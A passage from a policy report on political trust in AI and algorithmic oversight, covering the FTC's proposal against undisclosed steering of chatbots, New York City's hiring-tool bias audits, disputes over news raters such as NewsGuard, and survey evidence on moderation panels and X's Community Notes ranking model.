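Suppose the developer of the hiring tool advertises it as finding the best workers but quietly removes postcodes to narrow the gap between groups. In the earlier example, that change reduced the number of good workers from 64 to 61. An employer who cared only about performance could complain that the developer had misled it. Under the FTC's theory, the employer would have no reason to object if the developer had clearly explained the change and its effect on performance. The deception is the mismatch between the advertisement and the product, so even a large adjustment could be lawful if the developer disclosed it.

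### Why state law might have to give way

A company that distorts its system's answers to obey a state law would still be liable under the FTC's theory. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* reports that the agency also sees a conflict with Section 5 when a state law "requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers". Federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it.

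Colorado is the main example. The FTC argues that even the state's narrower 2026 law could make developers pay for discrimination by their customers, and that developers might alter their systems' answers to reduce this risk.

A state law can conflict with a federal one because a company cannot obey both, or because the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. The FTC's own remedy makes the first kind of conflict hard to show. Sayyed (2026) explains in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that a company can adjust its system as the state requires and tell consumers that it has done so. The developer of the hiring tool could satisfy both Colorado and the FTC with the same notice.

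The remaining argument is obstruction. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC could argue that state laws push developers into changes that are difficult to disclose fully. This has some merit, because a developer may not be able to say how retraining a model changed each of its answers. But Moriarty says that courts have narrowed this kind of preemption and that the FTC never identifies a state law that conflicts with Section 5.

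A policy statement is also not binding law, so only a court could settle the question. In comments to the FTC, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF (2026) cite a 2010 case in which an appeals court threw out a Federal Communications Commission order against the internet provider Comcast. The commission had tried to enforce its own policy statement without sufficient basis in statute. The FTC's proposal could still influence companies, since an investigation is expensive even for a company that would win in court.

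### The supporters' case

Supporters can cite repeated findings that most popular chatbots lean left, including ratings in which many Democrats also perceived that slant. *AI has an opinion and it usually leans left* (Elliot, 2026), a Fox News opinion article, presents the FTC proposal as protecting users' right to know a model's agenda. Supporters also worry about what Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics* calls "hidden design choices". That article mentions a test in which Gemini, asked about all 100 US senators, named several Republicans and no Democrats as violating its hate speech policies. Like the raw figures on suspended Twitter accounts, this suspicious-looking result can't show bias without a comparison of what the senators had said.

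The argument for disclosure is stronger, because users can't easily detect a slant for themselves. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), FDD, a national security think tank, calls the proposal an important step but wants it to go further. FDD says American chatbots too often cite state-aligned foreign media on international conflicts, and it wants them to disclose when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by a hostile government. This part of the argument does not depend on whether someone is a Democrat or a Republican.

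Some evidence also suggests that information about bias matters to consumers, which is part of the legal test. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, warnings of partisan bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. If users rely on a system less once they know it is biased, a company that conceals a bias is withholding something they would want to know.

But the FTC's theory of deception requires deliberate steering, which a measured slant does not prove. A model can lean left because of the text it learned from, even if its developer tried to make it neutral. The FTC would need evidence of what the developer intended, such as training instructions or internal messages, and of what the developer told the public. Sayyed says the FTC's main evidence of secret steering is a single news report about an employee's remarks.

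Disclosure itself seems popular. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. They do not report the figure by party, so it is unclear whether Democrats and Republicans agree. People could also support publishing prompts without trusting the FTC to decide which ones are ideological.

### Why groups on the left and right object

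Sayyed agrees that AI companies have no exemption from consumer law and that the FTC was right to act against false claims that a product can replace a lawyer or detect weapons. But he objects that, in its new theory, the FTC assumes what it should have to prove. Courts and the agency usually treat vague slogans as harmless exaggeration, not as promises. The FTC also relies on a figure that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. That may show that people rely on AI, but they could do so while expecting it to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

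He also finds the theory one-sided. Its examples of improper goals include "equity" and avoiding disparate impact, while a footnote exempts some refusals and limits for cybersecurity. Yet a hidden safety rule also prevents users from getting what they asked for. The FTC could answer that people expect a chatbot to refuse to help with hacking but don't expect it to change facts about history. That is plausible and a survey could test it, but the agency offers no such evidence.

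Sayyed proposes a version that would apply equally to left-wing and right-wing bias. The FTC would act against any undisclosed goal that clearly departs from what consumers demonstrably expect. It would concentrate on checkable claims, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to use, and would not try to decide whether marriage advice or a persuasive essay was "accurate".

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaign on civil liberties and technology, want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that a model has no unaltered, neutral state to return to, because developers must make choices about its behaviour to turn it into a useful assistant. They compare the policy to a federal agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a warning about their ideology. A future FTC could use the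 same power against what it considered false claims about climate science or vaccines.

These groups think the July order may well be lawful for the government's own purchases, since the government can generally choose which speech to adopt. But they object to extending the same list of disfavoured ideas to products that everyone else uses.

Free-market organisations share much of this concern. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the R Street Institute agrees with the FTC that conflicting state rules are a problem and wants Congress to set a national framework, but it opposes what it calls "algorithmic speech policing". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Public Comment re* that the FTC is claiming the power to decide which views are truthful, and it also objects to Colorado's new law. TechFreedom, a technology policy group,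 says that making companies admit to ideological bias would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The FTC would probably reply, as Arnold & Porter suggest, that it is targeting only misleading commercial claims, which the amendment does not protect.

The critics all believe that this agency should not judge political bias in AI, but they disagree about state regulation. EFF and its co-signatories defend states' power to require audits and fight discrimination, while R Street and Cato want to restrict that power. The critics are also organisations with long-standing commitments to free speech, so their shared view does not show that ordinary Democrats and Republicans would agree.

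Requiring companies to disclose facts may be easier to accept than having officials judge ideology. EFF and its co-signatories think a law requiring companies to publish their system prompts might survive a constitutional challenge, because the prompts already exist and companies wouldn't have to admit to a political agenda. Under the July order, publishing a prompt is already one way to comply. Publication would probably have exposed Google's hidden instructions to Gemini quickly. It would reveal much less about a slant that comes from training, which can exist without any instruction in the prompt.

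### Is measuring social bias ideological?

Some researchers object to the way the administration contrasts fairness with accuracy. In early 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal science agency, told its research partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias" and dropped "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. In *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, Smith (2025) replied that unequal performance is a measurable fault in a product. Smith and colleagues had studied ten varieties of English and found that ChatGPT's replies to varieties other than standard American and British English were 9% worse for comprehension, 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension.

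A second result shows that reducing bias can increase accuracy. Smith and colleagues asked image generators for pictures of financial analysts, and only 16% of the pictures included women, although women hold 43.9% of those jobs in the United States. Raising the share towards 43.9% would make the pictures both less stereotyped and more accurate. By contrast, Gemini's adjustment made its pictures of popes less accurate.

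The NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of wrongly claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. The FTC's legal theory is narrower than that and concerns undisclosed steering, but the agency's examples do encourage people to see equity and accuracy as opposites. Neither side can rely on a general rule about how addressing bias affects accuracy. Correcting prejudiced hiring records could help an employer find better workers, but the equal-impact algorithms in Mourali and colleagues' experiments were less accurate overall.

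Measuring bias also doesn't determine what a developer should aim for. A developer could aim for women to make up 43.9% of the pictured analysts because that matches the workforce, or 50% because girls might then find the career more appealing. The first aim is easier to defend as accuracy, and the second is closer to the "aspirational view of society" in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey. So someone can accept Smith's measurements as science and still regard a particular correction as political.

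### From debiasing to limits on military use

The word "woke" is also used outside debates about debiasing. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on how the military could use its models. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories recount that on 27 February Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and accused it of trying to make the military obey its terms of service. He also ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology.

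The complaint against Anthropic was about what it would let the military do, not how its chatbot Claude described race or answered political questions. Measured political slant would not explain why Anthropic was targeted either, since tests had rated Claude as more balanced than OpenAI's model. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories attribute part of the feud to a perception that Anthropic is left-aligned and employs "radical" Democrats. They contrast its treatment with that of xAI, which they say has faced no FTC investigation despite evidence that someone there had altered Grok's answers.

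The comparison is imperfect, because xAI was not refusing the Pentagon anything, and the administration may have had military reasons for its anger at Anthropic. It is also a single case, described by opponents of the FTC's proposal. But it shows that officials can label a company's safety limits as political bias. The FTC's proposal exempts only some such limits, and the agency concedes in a footnote that the exact line on bias "may be difficult to draw". A company that restricts how customers use its model therefore can't be sure that officials will treat the restriction as a safety measure rather than ideology.

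## Can bias audits and outside auditors keep the trust of both parties?

Officials who don't want to judge bias themselves can leave the measuring to outsiders. Since 2023, New York City has required many employers to have independent auditors check their hiring tools, and advertisers and platforms have used outside organisations to rate news sites and report harmful posts. New York's law leaves so many choices open that supporters and critics of a hiring tool can cite the same audit. Republican officials have accused several raters of online content of partisanship, despite the raters' independence.

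### The judgements inside an audit

The auditor of a hiring tool must decide what to examine, obtain records of past applicants, sort the applicants into groups, compare the results and write a report. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York's rules leave much of this to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool and how to interpret the evidence. The rules do not specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision.

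| Choice | Why people may disagree about it |
|---|---|
| Which groups to compare | An audit of race and sex will miss a tool that rejects older, disabled or conservative applicants |
| Which metric to use | Some metrics test for equal results, others for equal treatment of equal scores |
| Which threshold counts as a problem | A strict one puts pressure on employers to adjust their results, and a loose one lets large gaps pass |
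| Who pays | An employer may shop for a lenient auditor, while a public agency answers to politicians |
| What to publish | A single verdict is easy to read but hides the choices behind it |

An auditor's choice of metric is the choice most likely to divide the parties. The hypothetical hiring tool's impact ratio of 0.6 looks bad, but the people it selected succeeded at the same rate in both groups. Since Democrats tend to favour equal impact and Republicans equal treatment, an auditor who publishes only one of these numbers will seem to have taken a side. If the auditor published both, neither party could complain that the number it cares about was missing. The parties would still disagree, though, and the employer would need records of how well its recruits performed.

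Some auditors think a purely mathematical view of bias can't prevent discrimination. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) makes this argument, so its criteria for New York audits also cover risk assessment and how the company governs its system.

### What New York requires

Local Law 144, which New York's city council passed in 2021, covers automated tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

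The auditor uses the impact ratio to compare applicants by race, ethnicity and sex, and by combinations of these. The law sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.6 would have to publish that figure but could keep using the tool, unless someone showed that it broke a separate law against discrimination. New York's law avoids some of the conflict over Colorado's 2024 law because it does not require employers to prevent unequal results. An employer might still adjust its tool to avoid publishing an embarrassing number.

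When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this can't reliably detect bias, because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 50 from each group score above the median, so the ratio is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them come from group A, the ratio for interviews is 0.11. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, which became one of the busiest auditors under the law, so the objection does not come only from campaigners.

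### Few audits and little enforcement

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The team, led by a researcher at the American Civil Liberties Union, found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

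This doesn't prove that most employers broke the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human judgement. An employer can decide that its recruiters have the final say and publish nothing. Wright and colleagues, whose earlier study Gerchick and colleagues summarise, called this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

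In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, called enforcement "ineffective". The DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the DCWP. According to DLA Piper, the department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the department was enforcing its rules more aggressively in general under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, though that does not show how it was handling hiring tools.

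### What a published audit certifies

The published results can support opposite headlines. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the EEOC's rule of thumb. Wright and colleagues, using a smaller set of reports, found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 20 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio would be 56%.

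All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the White rate. The rest showed no clear pattern in which group had the lower rate. People who expect these tools to disadvantage minorities and people who doubt it could both find support in these results.

The auditors also lacked a lot of data. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the others. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. That group's selection rate could then be as low as

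number known to be selected ÷ (number known to have applied + number unknown).

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and the sex of another 30 applicants is unknown. If all 30 were women and the tool rejected them, the rate for women would be 45 ÷ 130, or 0.35, and the ratio would be 0.69. If the tool selected all 30, the ratio would be 1.15, in favour of women. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

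Readers may learn little about an employer even from a complete audit that it publishes. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer publishing the audit. Auditors may also use invented test data when there are too few real records. In one case, the test scores came from a random number generator, so they couldn't show how the tool treats real applicants.

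An audit under Local Law 144 certifies that an independent auditor calculated certain ratios from a particular dataset. It doesn't certify that the tool is fair or that the employer's use of it is legal. But one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no tool that the auditor had failed.

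Auditors also have a commercial interest. The audit firm behind *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) sells software that runs New York audits at a fraction of the usual cost. Cheaper audits could encourage more employers to comply, but a firm that depends on employers for business has a reason not to upset them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive of audits, clear guidelines for auditors' verdicts and fuller reporting of missing data. These changes would make it easier for people who distrust an auditor to check its work.

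### Politics and the data an algorithm may use

Auditors may also have to judge whether a tool should use a particular piece of information. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 Americans about an algorithm that helps judges make bail decisions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it was fair to use each of eight facts about a defendant.

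The more conservative participants were, the fairer they considered the use of most of these facts. Each step on a five-point political scale raised the average rating by 0.24 points, or about one point from one end to the other. The study's regression also gives estimates for otherwise similar people in its baseline group:

| Fact about the defendant | Very liberal | Very conservative |
|---|---|---|
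| Description of the current charge | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Number of juvenile felonies | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Number of juvenile misdemeanours | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Race | 1.1 | 1.8 |

On these estimates, both ends of the political spectrum accept using the current charge and reject using race. They disagree about juvenile misdemeanours, where their ratings fall on opposite sides of the midpoint of 4. People of all political leanings also ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order. A politically mixed group of auditors might therefore agree on which facts are more acceptable but disagree about which are acceptable enough to use.

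Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer that political leaning may be a critical kind of diversity to consider when choosing members of oversight bodies, at least in the United States. Age, education, race and gender had little consistent connection with the ratings, so a board diverse in those respects could still be politically one-sided. Experience was also linked to the ratings, with people who had attended a bail hearing rating the use of juvenile records 0.7 to 0.8 points less fair than people who had not.

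The study supports including people with different views on such a body, but it did not test whether the public would trust a mixed body more. About half the participants were liberal and a quarter were conservative. Few were very conservative, so the estimates for that group are uncertain.

### NewsGuard and the advertisers

Hiring audits have caused much less partisan conflict than ratings of news and social media. NewsGuard, for example, scores the reliability of more than 35,000 publishers. Its customers include advertisers that want to keep their brands off unreliable sites. The company says its criteria are public and apolitical, and that outlets across the political spectrum have complained about low scores.

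Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, wrote in November 2024 that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. A month later he complained that NewsGuard seemed to give major left-leaning outlets a "free pass". As with Twitter's suspensions, testing the second charge would require comparing left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that behaved alike.

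The FTC's legal case did not depend on whether the ratings were biased. Ferguson explained in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers or their agencies had agreed to use shared lists to withhold advertising from certain publishers. Such an agreement between competitors could break antitrust law even if every rating were accurate. An advertising agency that bought the ratings and made its own decisions would not be colluding.

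In May 2025 the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records since 2018, including its methods and customers' names. NewsGuard produced 41,183 pages and said that its legal costs had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the services under investigation. It sued in February 2026, claiming that the FTC was punishing it for its journalism. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) maintains that its ratings are nonpartisan but argues that the FTC would be violating the First Amendment even if they weren't. Ferguson replied that the agency had not singled NewsGuard out, since 17 such demands were still outstanding. He added that legal costs are a normal part of an investigation, and that NewsGuard did not claim to have changed anything it published.

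The FTC also restricted NewsGuard's customers. In September 2025 it allowed the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic to merge on a condition that, according to NewsGuard, effectively stopped them from using its ratings. Public Knowledge's *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* objected that the order ignored the merger's far more likely effects on competition. In April 2026 the FTC (2026) and a coalition of states announced action against what they called collusion between the largest advertising agencies. Three more groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, settled on essentially the same terms. They may not direct clients' money according to views on the accuracy of news reporting, or on whether an outlet follows journalistic standards, unless the client explicitly asks.

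The settlement still allows advertisers to request NewsGuard's ratings. But its restriction concerns what the ratings measure, not whether they are biased, so better methods or a more balanced staff would not lift it. It would apply equally to a rater that both parties considered fair.

The FTC dropped its demand for records the day after it announced the April action, saying the settlement had made them unnecessary. Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to suspend the merger condition while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. That ruling didn't decide whether the FTC had retaliated. NewsGuard appealed, and its lawyer argued on 6 October that the First Amendment restrains the government and protects private parties (MediaPost, *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition*, 2026). The appeals judges asked what harm the FTC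 had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media, did better in court. It said the FTC had demanded its records in retaliation for a 2023 report that ads appeared beside pro-Nazi posts on X, according to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*. A judge blocked the demand in August 2025, and an appeals court kept the block in place that October (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025). Evidently, a rater can win a court's protection without being politically neutral, although neutrality may matter a great deal to the public.

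### Three other disputes

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British non-profit, also rated news sites for advertisers. In December 2022 it listed the ten American sites it considered most at risk of spreading disinformation. Most were conservative, and one was the libertarian magazine Reason. Critics objected to the list and to GDI's definition of disinformation, which covers harmful narratives as well as false statements. GDI's defenders can answer that people often mislead others with selected facts. But the parties disagree about which narratives are harmful, so this definition is harder to apply neutrally than a test of whether a statement is false.

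GDI had also received money from the State Department, which made it easier to portray as an arm of the government. Texas and two conservative outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, sued the department over its support for such raters in 2023. The FTC later demanded GDI's records, and in September 2025 GDI asked the agency to withdraw the demand. That December the State Department, by then under Trump, announced a visa ban on GDI's head, Clare Melford.

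In 2021 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against hate and false claims online, attributed 65% of the antivaccine content in a sample from Facebook and Twitter to twelve people. Facebook replied that CCDH had relied on a narrow sample, and that the twelve accounted for about 0.05% of views of vaccine-related content on its platform. Both figures could be right, because CCDH measured a share of antivaccine content and Facebook measured a share of views of all vaccine-related content, including accurate information.

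X sued CCDH in 2023, alleging that it had improperly collected data for reports that drove advertisers away. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish CCDH for its speech, and X appealed. The State Department's action in December 2025 also targeted CCDH's head, Imran Ahmed. A judge temporarily barred the government from detaining Ahmed, who is a permanent resident of the United States.

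During the 2020 election, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, helped run a partnership that reported misleading posts to platforms. Republicans in Congress called this censorship on the government's behalf, partly because public officials could send complaints through the partnership. The researchers replied that the platforms made their own decisions and, by the partnership's count, took no action on about two-thirds of the links it reported. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a broader case about federal pressure on platforms, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the government had censored anyone. By then Stanford had cut the observatory back sharply after costly lawsuits and congressional inquiries, though the university denied that it was dismantling the group.

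NewsGuard relied on customers, CCDH on donors and the observatory on a university, and all three were still accused of bias. Some complaints concerned choices a rater could change, such as accepting government money or using a vague definition. But these are well-known disputes, so they leave out raters that nobody attacked. The accusers were also mostly politicians, companies and publishers, so the disputes do not show how much ordinary Republicans or Democrats trusted the raters.

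### Would an audit change anyone's mind?

Lima, Mourali, Kozyreva, Stray and their colleagues asked participants in their experiments about algorithms, moderation decisions and chatbot answers, but none of them showed participants an audit result or a certification label. The experiments therefore don't show whether a clean audit would reassure Republicans as much as Democrats, or whether either party would accept a finding it disliked. Without such evidence, nobody can claim that audits have legitimacy across party lines.

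The closest evidence is the Leadership Conference's poll, in which majorities in both parties favoured testing AI for bias before its use. But respondents had not seen any test results. Some might change their minds once an auditor found a gap between groups and an employer had to decide what to do about it.

Bad audit results may also affect trust more than good ones. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, warnings of partisan bias weakened ChatGPT's influence, while the general notice about reducing bias had no noticeable effect. If people react to audits the same way, a company would gain little trust from a clean result and could lose a lot from a bad one. An employer in New York would then have one more reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

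## Whose decisions do both parties accept: experts, juries or cross-party votes?

One large survey has tested whether people would accept decisions they dislike from content moderators, but no comparable survey has covered AI auditors. Americans in both parties preferred small panels of experts to small panels of ordinary people. But Republicans rated a larger and better-qualified panel of ordinary people above the experts. Social media companies have adopted another method that shows a correction only if users who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful.

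### An experiment with imaginary panels

For *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 Americans in July and August 2023. Participants read about panels that decide whether a platform such as Facebook should label a piece of content "harmfully misleading". Each person rated both panels in each of ten pairs and said which one they would prefer.

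Some panels consisted of experts, either fact-checkers, journalists or specialists in the subject. Others consisted of laypeople drawn from the platform's users, a nationally representative pool or a politically balanced one. For comparison, participants also rated a computer algorithm, the head of the company and a coin flip.

Expert panels always had 3 members. Lay panels had 3, 30 or 3,000 members, who either had no qualifications or had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning. On both kinds of panel, members either discussed the content or judged it independently.

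Martel and colleagues told participants to suppose that they disagreed with each panel's decision. Participants then rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral:

- I would be satisfied with this panel handling the decision.
- It can be trusted.
- It cannot be fair and impartial (scored in reverse).
- Platforms should use it.
- It should be the authority that makes moderation decisions.

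The average of the five is the panel's legitimacy score. It roughly measures perceived legitimacy, although it also includes satisfaction and trust. The table gives the scores for the most basic version of each panel, which has no discussion and, for laypeople, three members and no test.

| Decision-maker | Legitimacy score |
|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 4.17 |
| Fact-checkers | 4.14 |
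| Journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced lay panel | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative lay panel | 3.45 |
| Lay panel of the platform's users | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

Participants thought these decisions were no more legitimate when made by a company's chief executive than when made by a coin flip. A platform that wants people to accept decisions they dislike therefore has a good reason to let someone else make them.

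### When lay panels matched experts

Lay panels scored higher with 30 members than with three, but increasing the size from 30 to 3,000 brought no further gain. The knowledge test also raised their scores, and discussion usually did too. One exception was the basic politically balanced panel, where discussion made almost no difference. Perhaps participants expected three people with opposing politics to argue without making progress.

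The effects of these improvements were largely additive. A nationally representative panel of 30 people who had passed the test and discussed the content scored 4.21, and a politically balanced one scored 4.15. Neither differed significantly from specialists who judged independently (4.17). Specialists who discussed the content scored higher, at about 4.33. But when participants had to choose between two panels, they picked the best lay panels 67% to 68% of the time, about as often as the strongest expert panels, whose members held discussions (66%). The comparison slightly favours the lay panels, because participants never saw a panel of 30 experts.

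The parties disagreed mainly about experts. Republicans rated every kind of expert panel lower than Democrats did, and the gap was wider for fact-checkers than for specialists. They still rated both above any basic lay panel. Republicans rated a larger lay panel with the test and discussion above experts who held discussions, while Democrats still preferred the experts. Independents rated the two about equally (4.01 for laypeople and 3.98 for experts).

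Democrats and Republicans gave lay panels similar scores. A platform that wants the smallest gap between the parties should therefore choose a large, qualified lay panel, even though Democrats prefer experts.

Republicans don't seem to object to expertise itself, since they too gave most lay panels higher scores when members had passed the knowledge test. Martel and colleagues infer that Republicans' doubts are more about who the experts are than what they know. If so, a panel of experts with different politics might do better than either option, but the experiment did not include one.

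All these scores are modest. Among Republicans, only specialists who held discussions and the best lay panels came close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Martel and colleagues expected low scores because participants were imagining decisions they disagreed with. But participants never saw an actual decision, and someone who accepts a panel in the abstract may feel differently when it labels a post they believe. The survey was about private companies in the United States, so it doesn't show whether Americans would accept the same panel if a government agency appointed it, or if it judged a chatbot's political slant instead of social media posts.

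When Meta dropped its American fact-checkers in 2025, it cited "too much censorship". Martel and colleagues question whether even its right-leaning users wanted this. Meta replaced the fact-checkers with a system modelled on X's Community Notes, which differs from all nine options in the experiment. Ordinary users do the rating, but their votes count only if they agree across political camps.

### How bridging-based ranking works

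Bridging-based ranking orders content by whether people who usually disagree approve of it. The best-known example is Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) launched in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

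A simple majority vote would let whichever camp had more raters publish what it liked. To prevent this, X has to know which raters usually disagree. It works this out from their past ratings, using a model that predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>

- **μ** is the global mean, a starting level shared by all ratings.
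- **i<sub>u</sub>**, the rater intercept, is how generous this person's ratings usually are.
- **i<sub>n</sub>**, the note intercept, is how helpful people find this note once the other terms are taken into account.
- **f<sub>u</sub>** and **f<sub>n</sub>** are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, on a scale with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

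"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. X looks for the values that bring the predictions closest to the real ratings, and repeats the calculation every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*).

A rater might approve of a note because they approve of most notes, because it suits their politics, or because it is useful whatever their politics. The rater intercept accounts for the first reason and the product of the viewpoints for the second. Only the note intercept measures approval that doesn't depend on who is rating, so X uses it as the note's score. X's main model publishes a note if it scores at least 0.40, has a viewpoint between -0.5 and 0.5, and passes a few other checks, such as having sufficiently more "helpful" than "not helpful" ratings. Since late 2025, X has also run a second model, which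 can publish notes with fewer ratings.

Suppose two notes each receive 100 ratings. The global mean is 0.5, all raters are equally generous (so their intercepts are 0), and the two camps have viewpoints of -1 and +1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the -1 camp | 95 of 95 | 47 of 50 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the +1 camp | 0 of 5 | 47 of 50 |
| Overall approval | 95% | 94% |
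| Note's viewpoint | -0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0 | 0.44 |

For Note A, the model predicts 0.5 + 0 + (-1 × -0.5) = 1 from the first camp and 0.5 + 0 + (1 × -0.5) = 0 from the second. Viewpoint explains every rating, so the note intercept is 0. Viewpoint can't explain why both camps like Note B, so the note intercept makes up the difference between the mean of 0.5 and the average rating of 0.94. X would publish Note B but not Note A, although Note A has slightly more approval overall.

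The real model is more cautious, because it pulls every value towards zero and pulls the intercepts five times as hard as the viewpoints. Laprevotte shows that this has roughly the same effect as giving every note about nine imaginary ratings that add nothing to its score. With k real ratings,

score ≈ unadjusted score × k ÷ (k + 9).

Note B's score falls to 0.44 × 100 ÷ 109 = 0.404, just enough for publication. With the same level of approval from only 50 raters, it would be 0.37, not yet enough. An extra "helpful" rating from someone who shares the note's viewpoint can even lower its score, because the rating raises the model's estimate of how partisan the note is.

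*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that X's algorithm learns whichever viewpoints best explain how people vote. Nobody at X therefore has to decide what counts as liberal or conservative. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check its decisions, which they can't do with a private panel of moderators.

### Do both parties trust the notes?

*Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) compared community notes with simpler warnings. The 1,810 American participants, balanced between supporters of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, viewed 36 social media posts, half of them misleading. One group saw no warnings. The other groups saw the misleading posts with a flag from expert fact-checkers, a flag from community fact-checkers, or a real community note explaining what was wrong.

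| Warning | Trust in the warning (0 to 1) | Increase in how misleading people rated the misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert flag | 0.59 | 7.1 points |
| Community flag | 0.57 | 6.0 points |
| Community note | 0.63 | 9.6 points |

People trusted the community's flag slightly less than the experts' flag, so they weren't simply more willing to believe their peers. Drolsbach and colleagues conclude that the explanation made the notes more trustworthy. But they did not test an explanation written by experts, which might have earned just as much trust. Meta and X could perhaps have gained much of the benefit by asking fact-checkers to give their reasons more prominently.

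Notes raised trust among both Biden and Trump supporters but did not narrow the gap between them. Average trust in notes was 0.68 among Biden supporters and 0.58 among Trump supporters, and the improvement over expert flags was larger for Biden supporters. The difference was clearest for misleading posts that suited the participant's own politics, where replacing an expert flag with a note raised trust by 6.4 points among Biden supporters and 2.3 points among Trump supporters. Still, Trump supporters rated most of the fact-checks they saw, including those from experts, as at least somewhat trustworthy.

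### Most notes never appear

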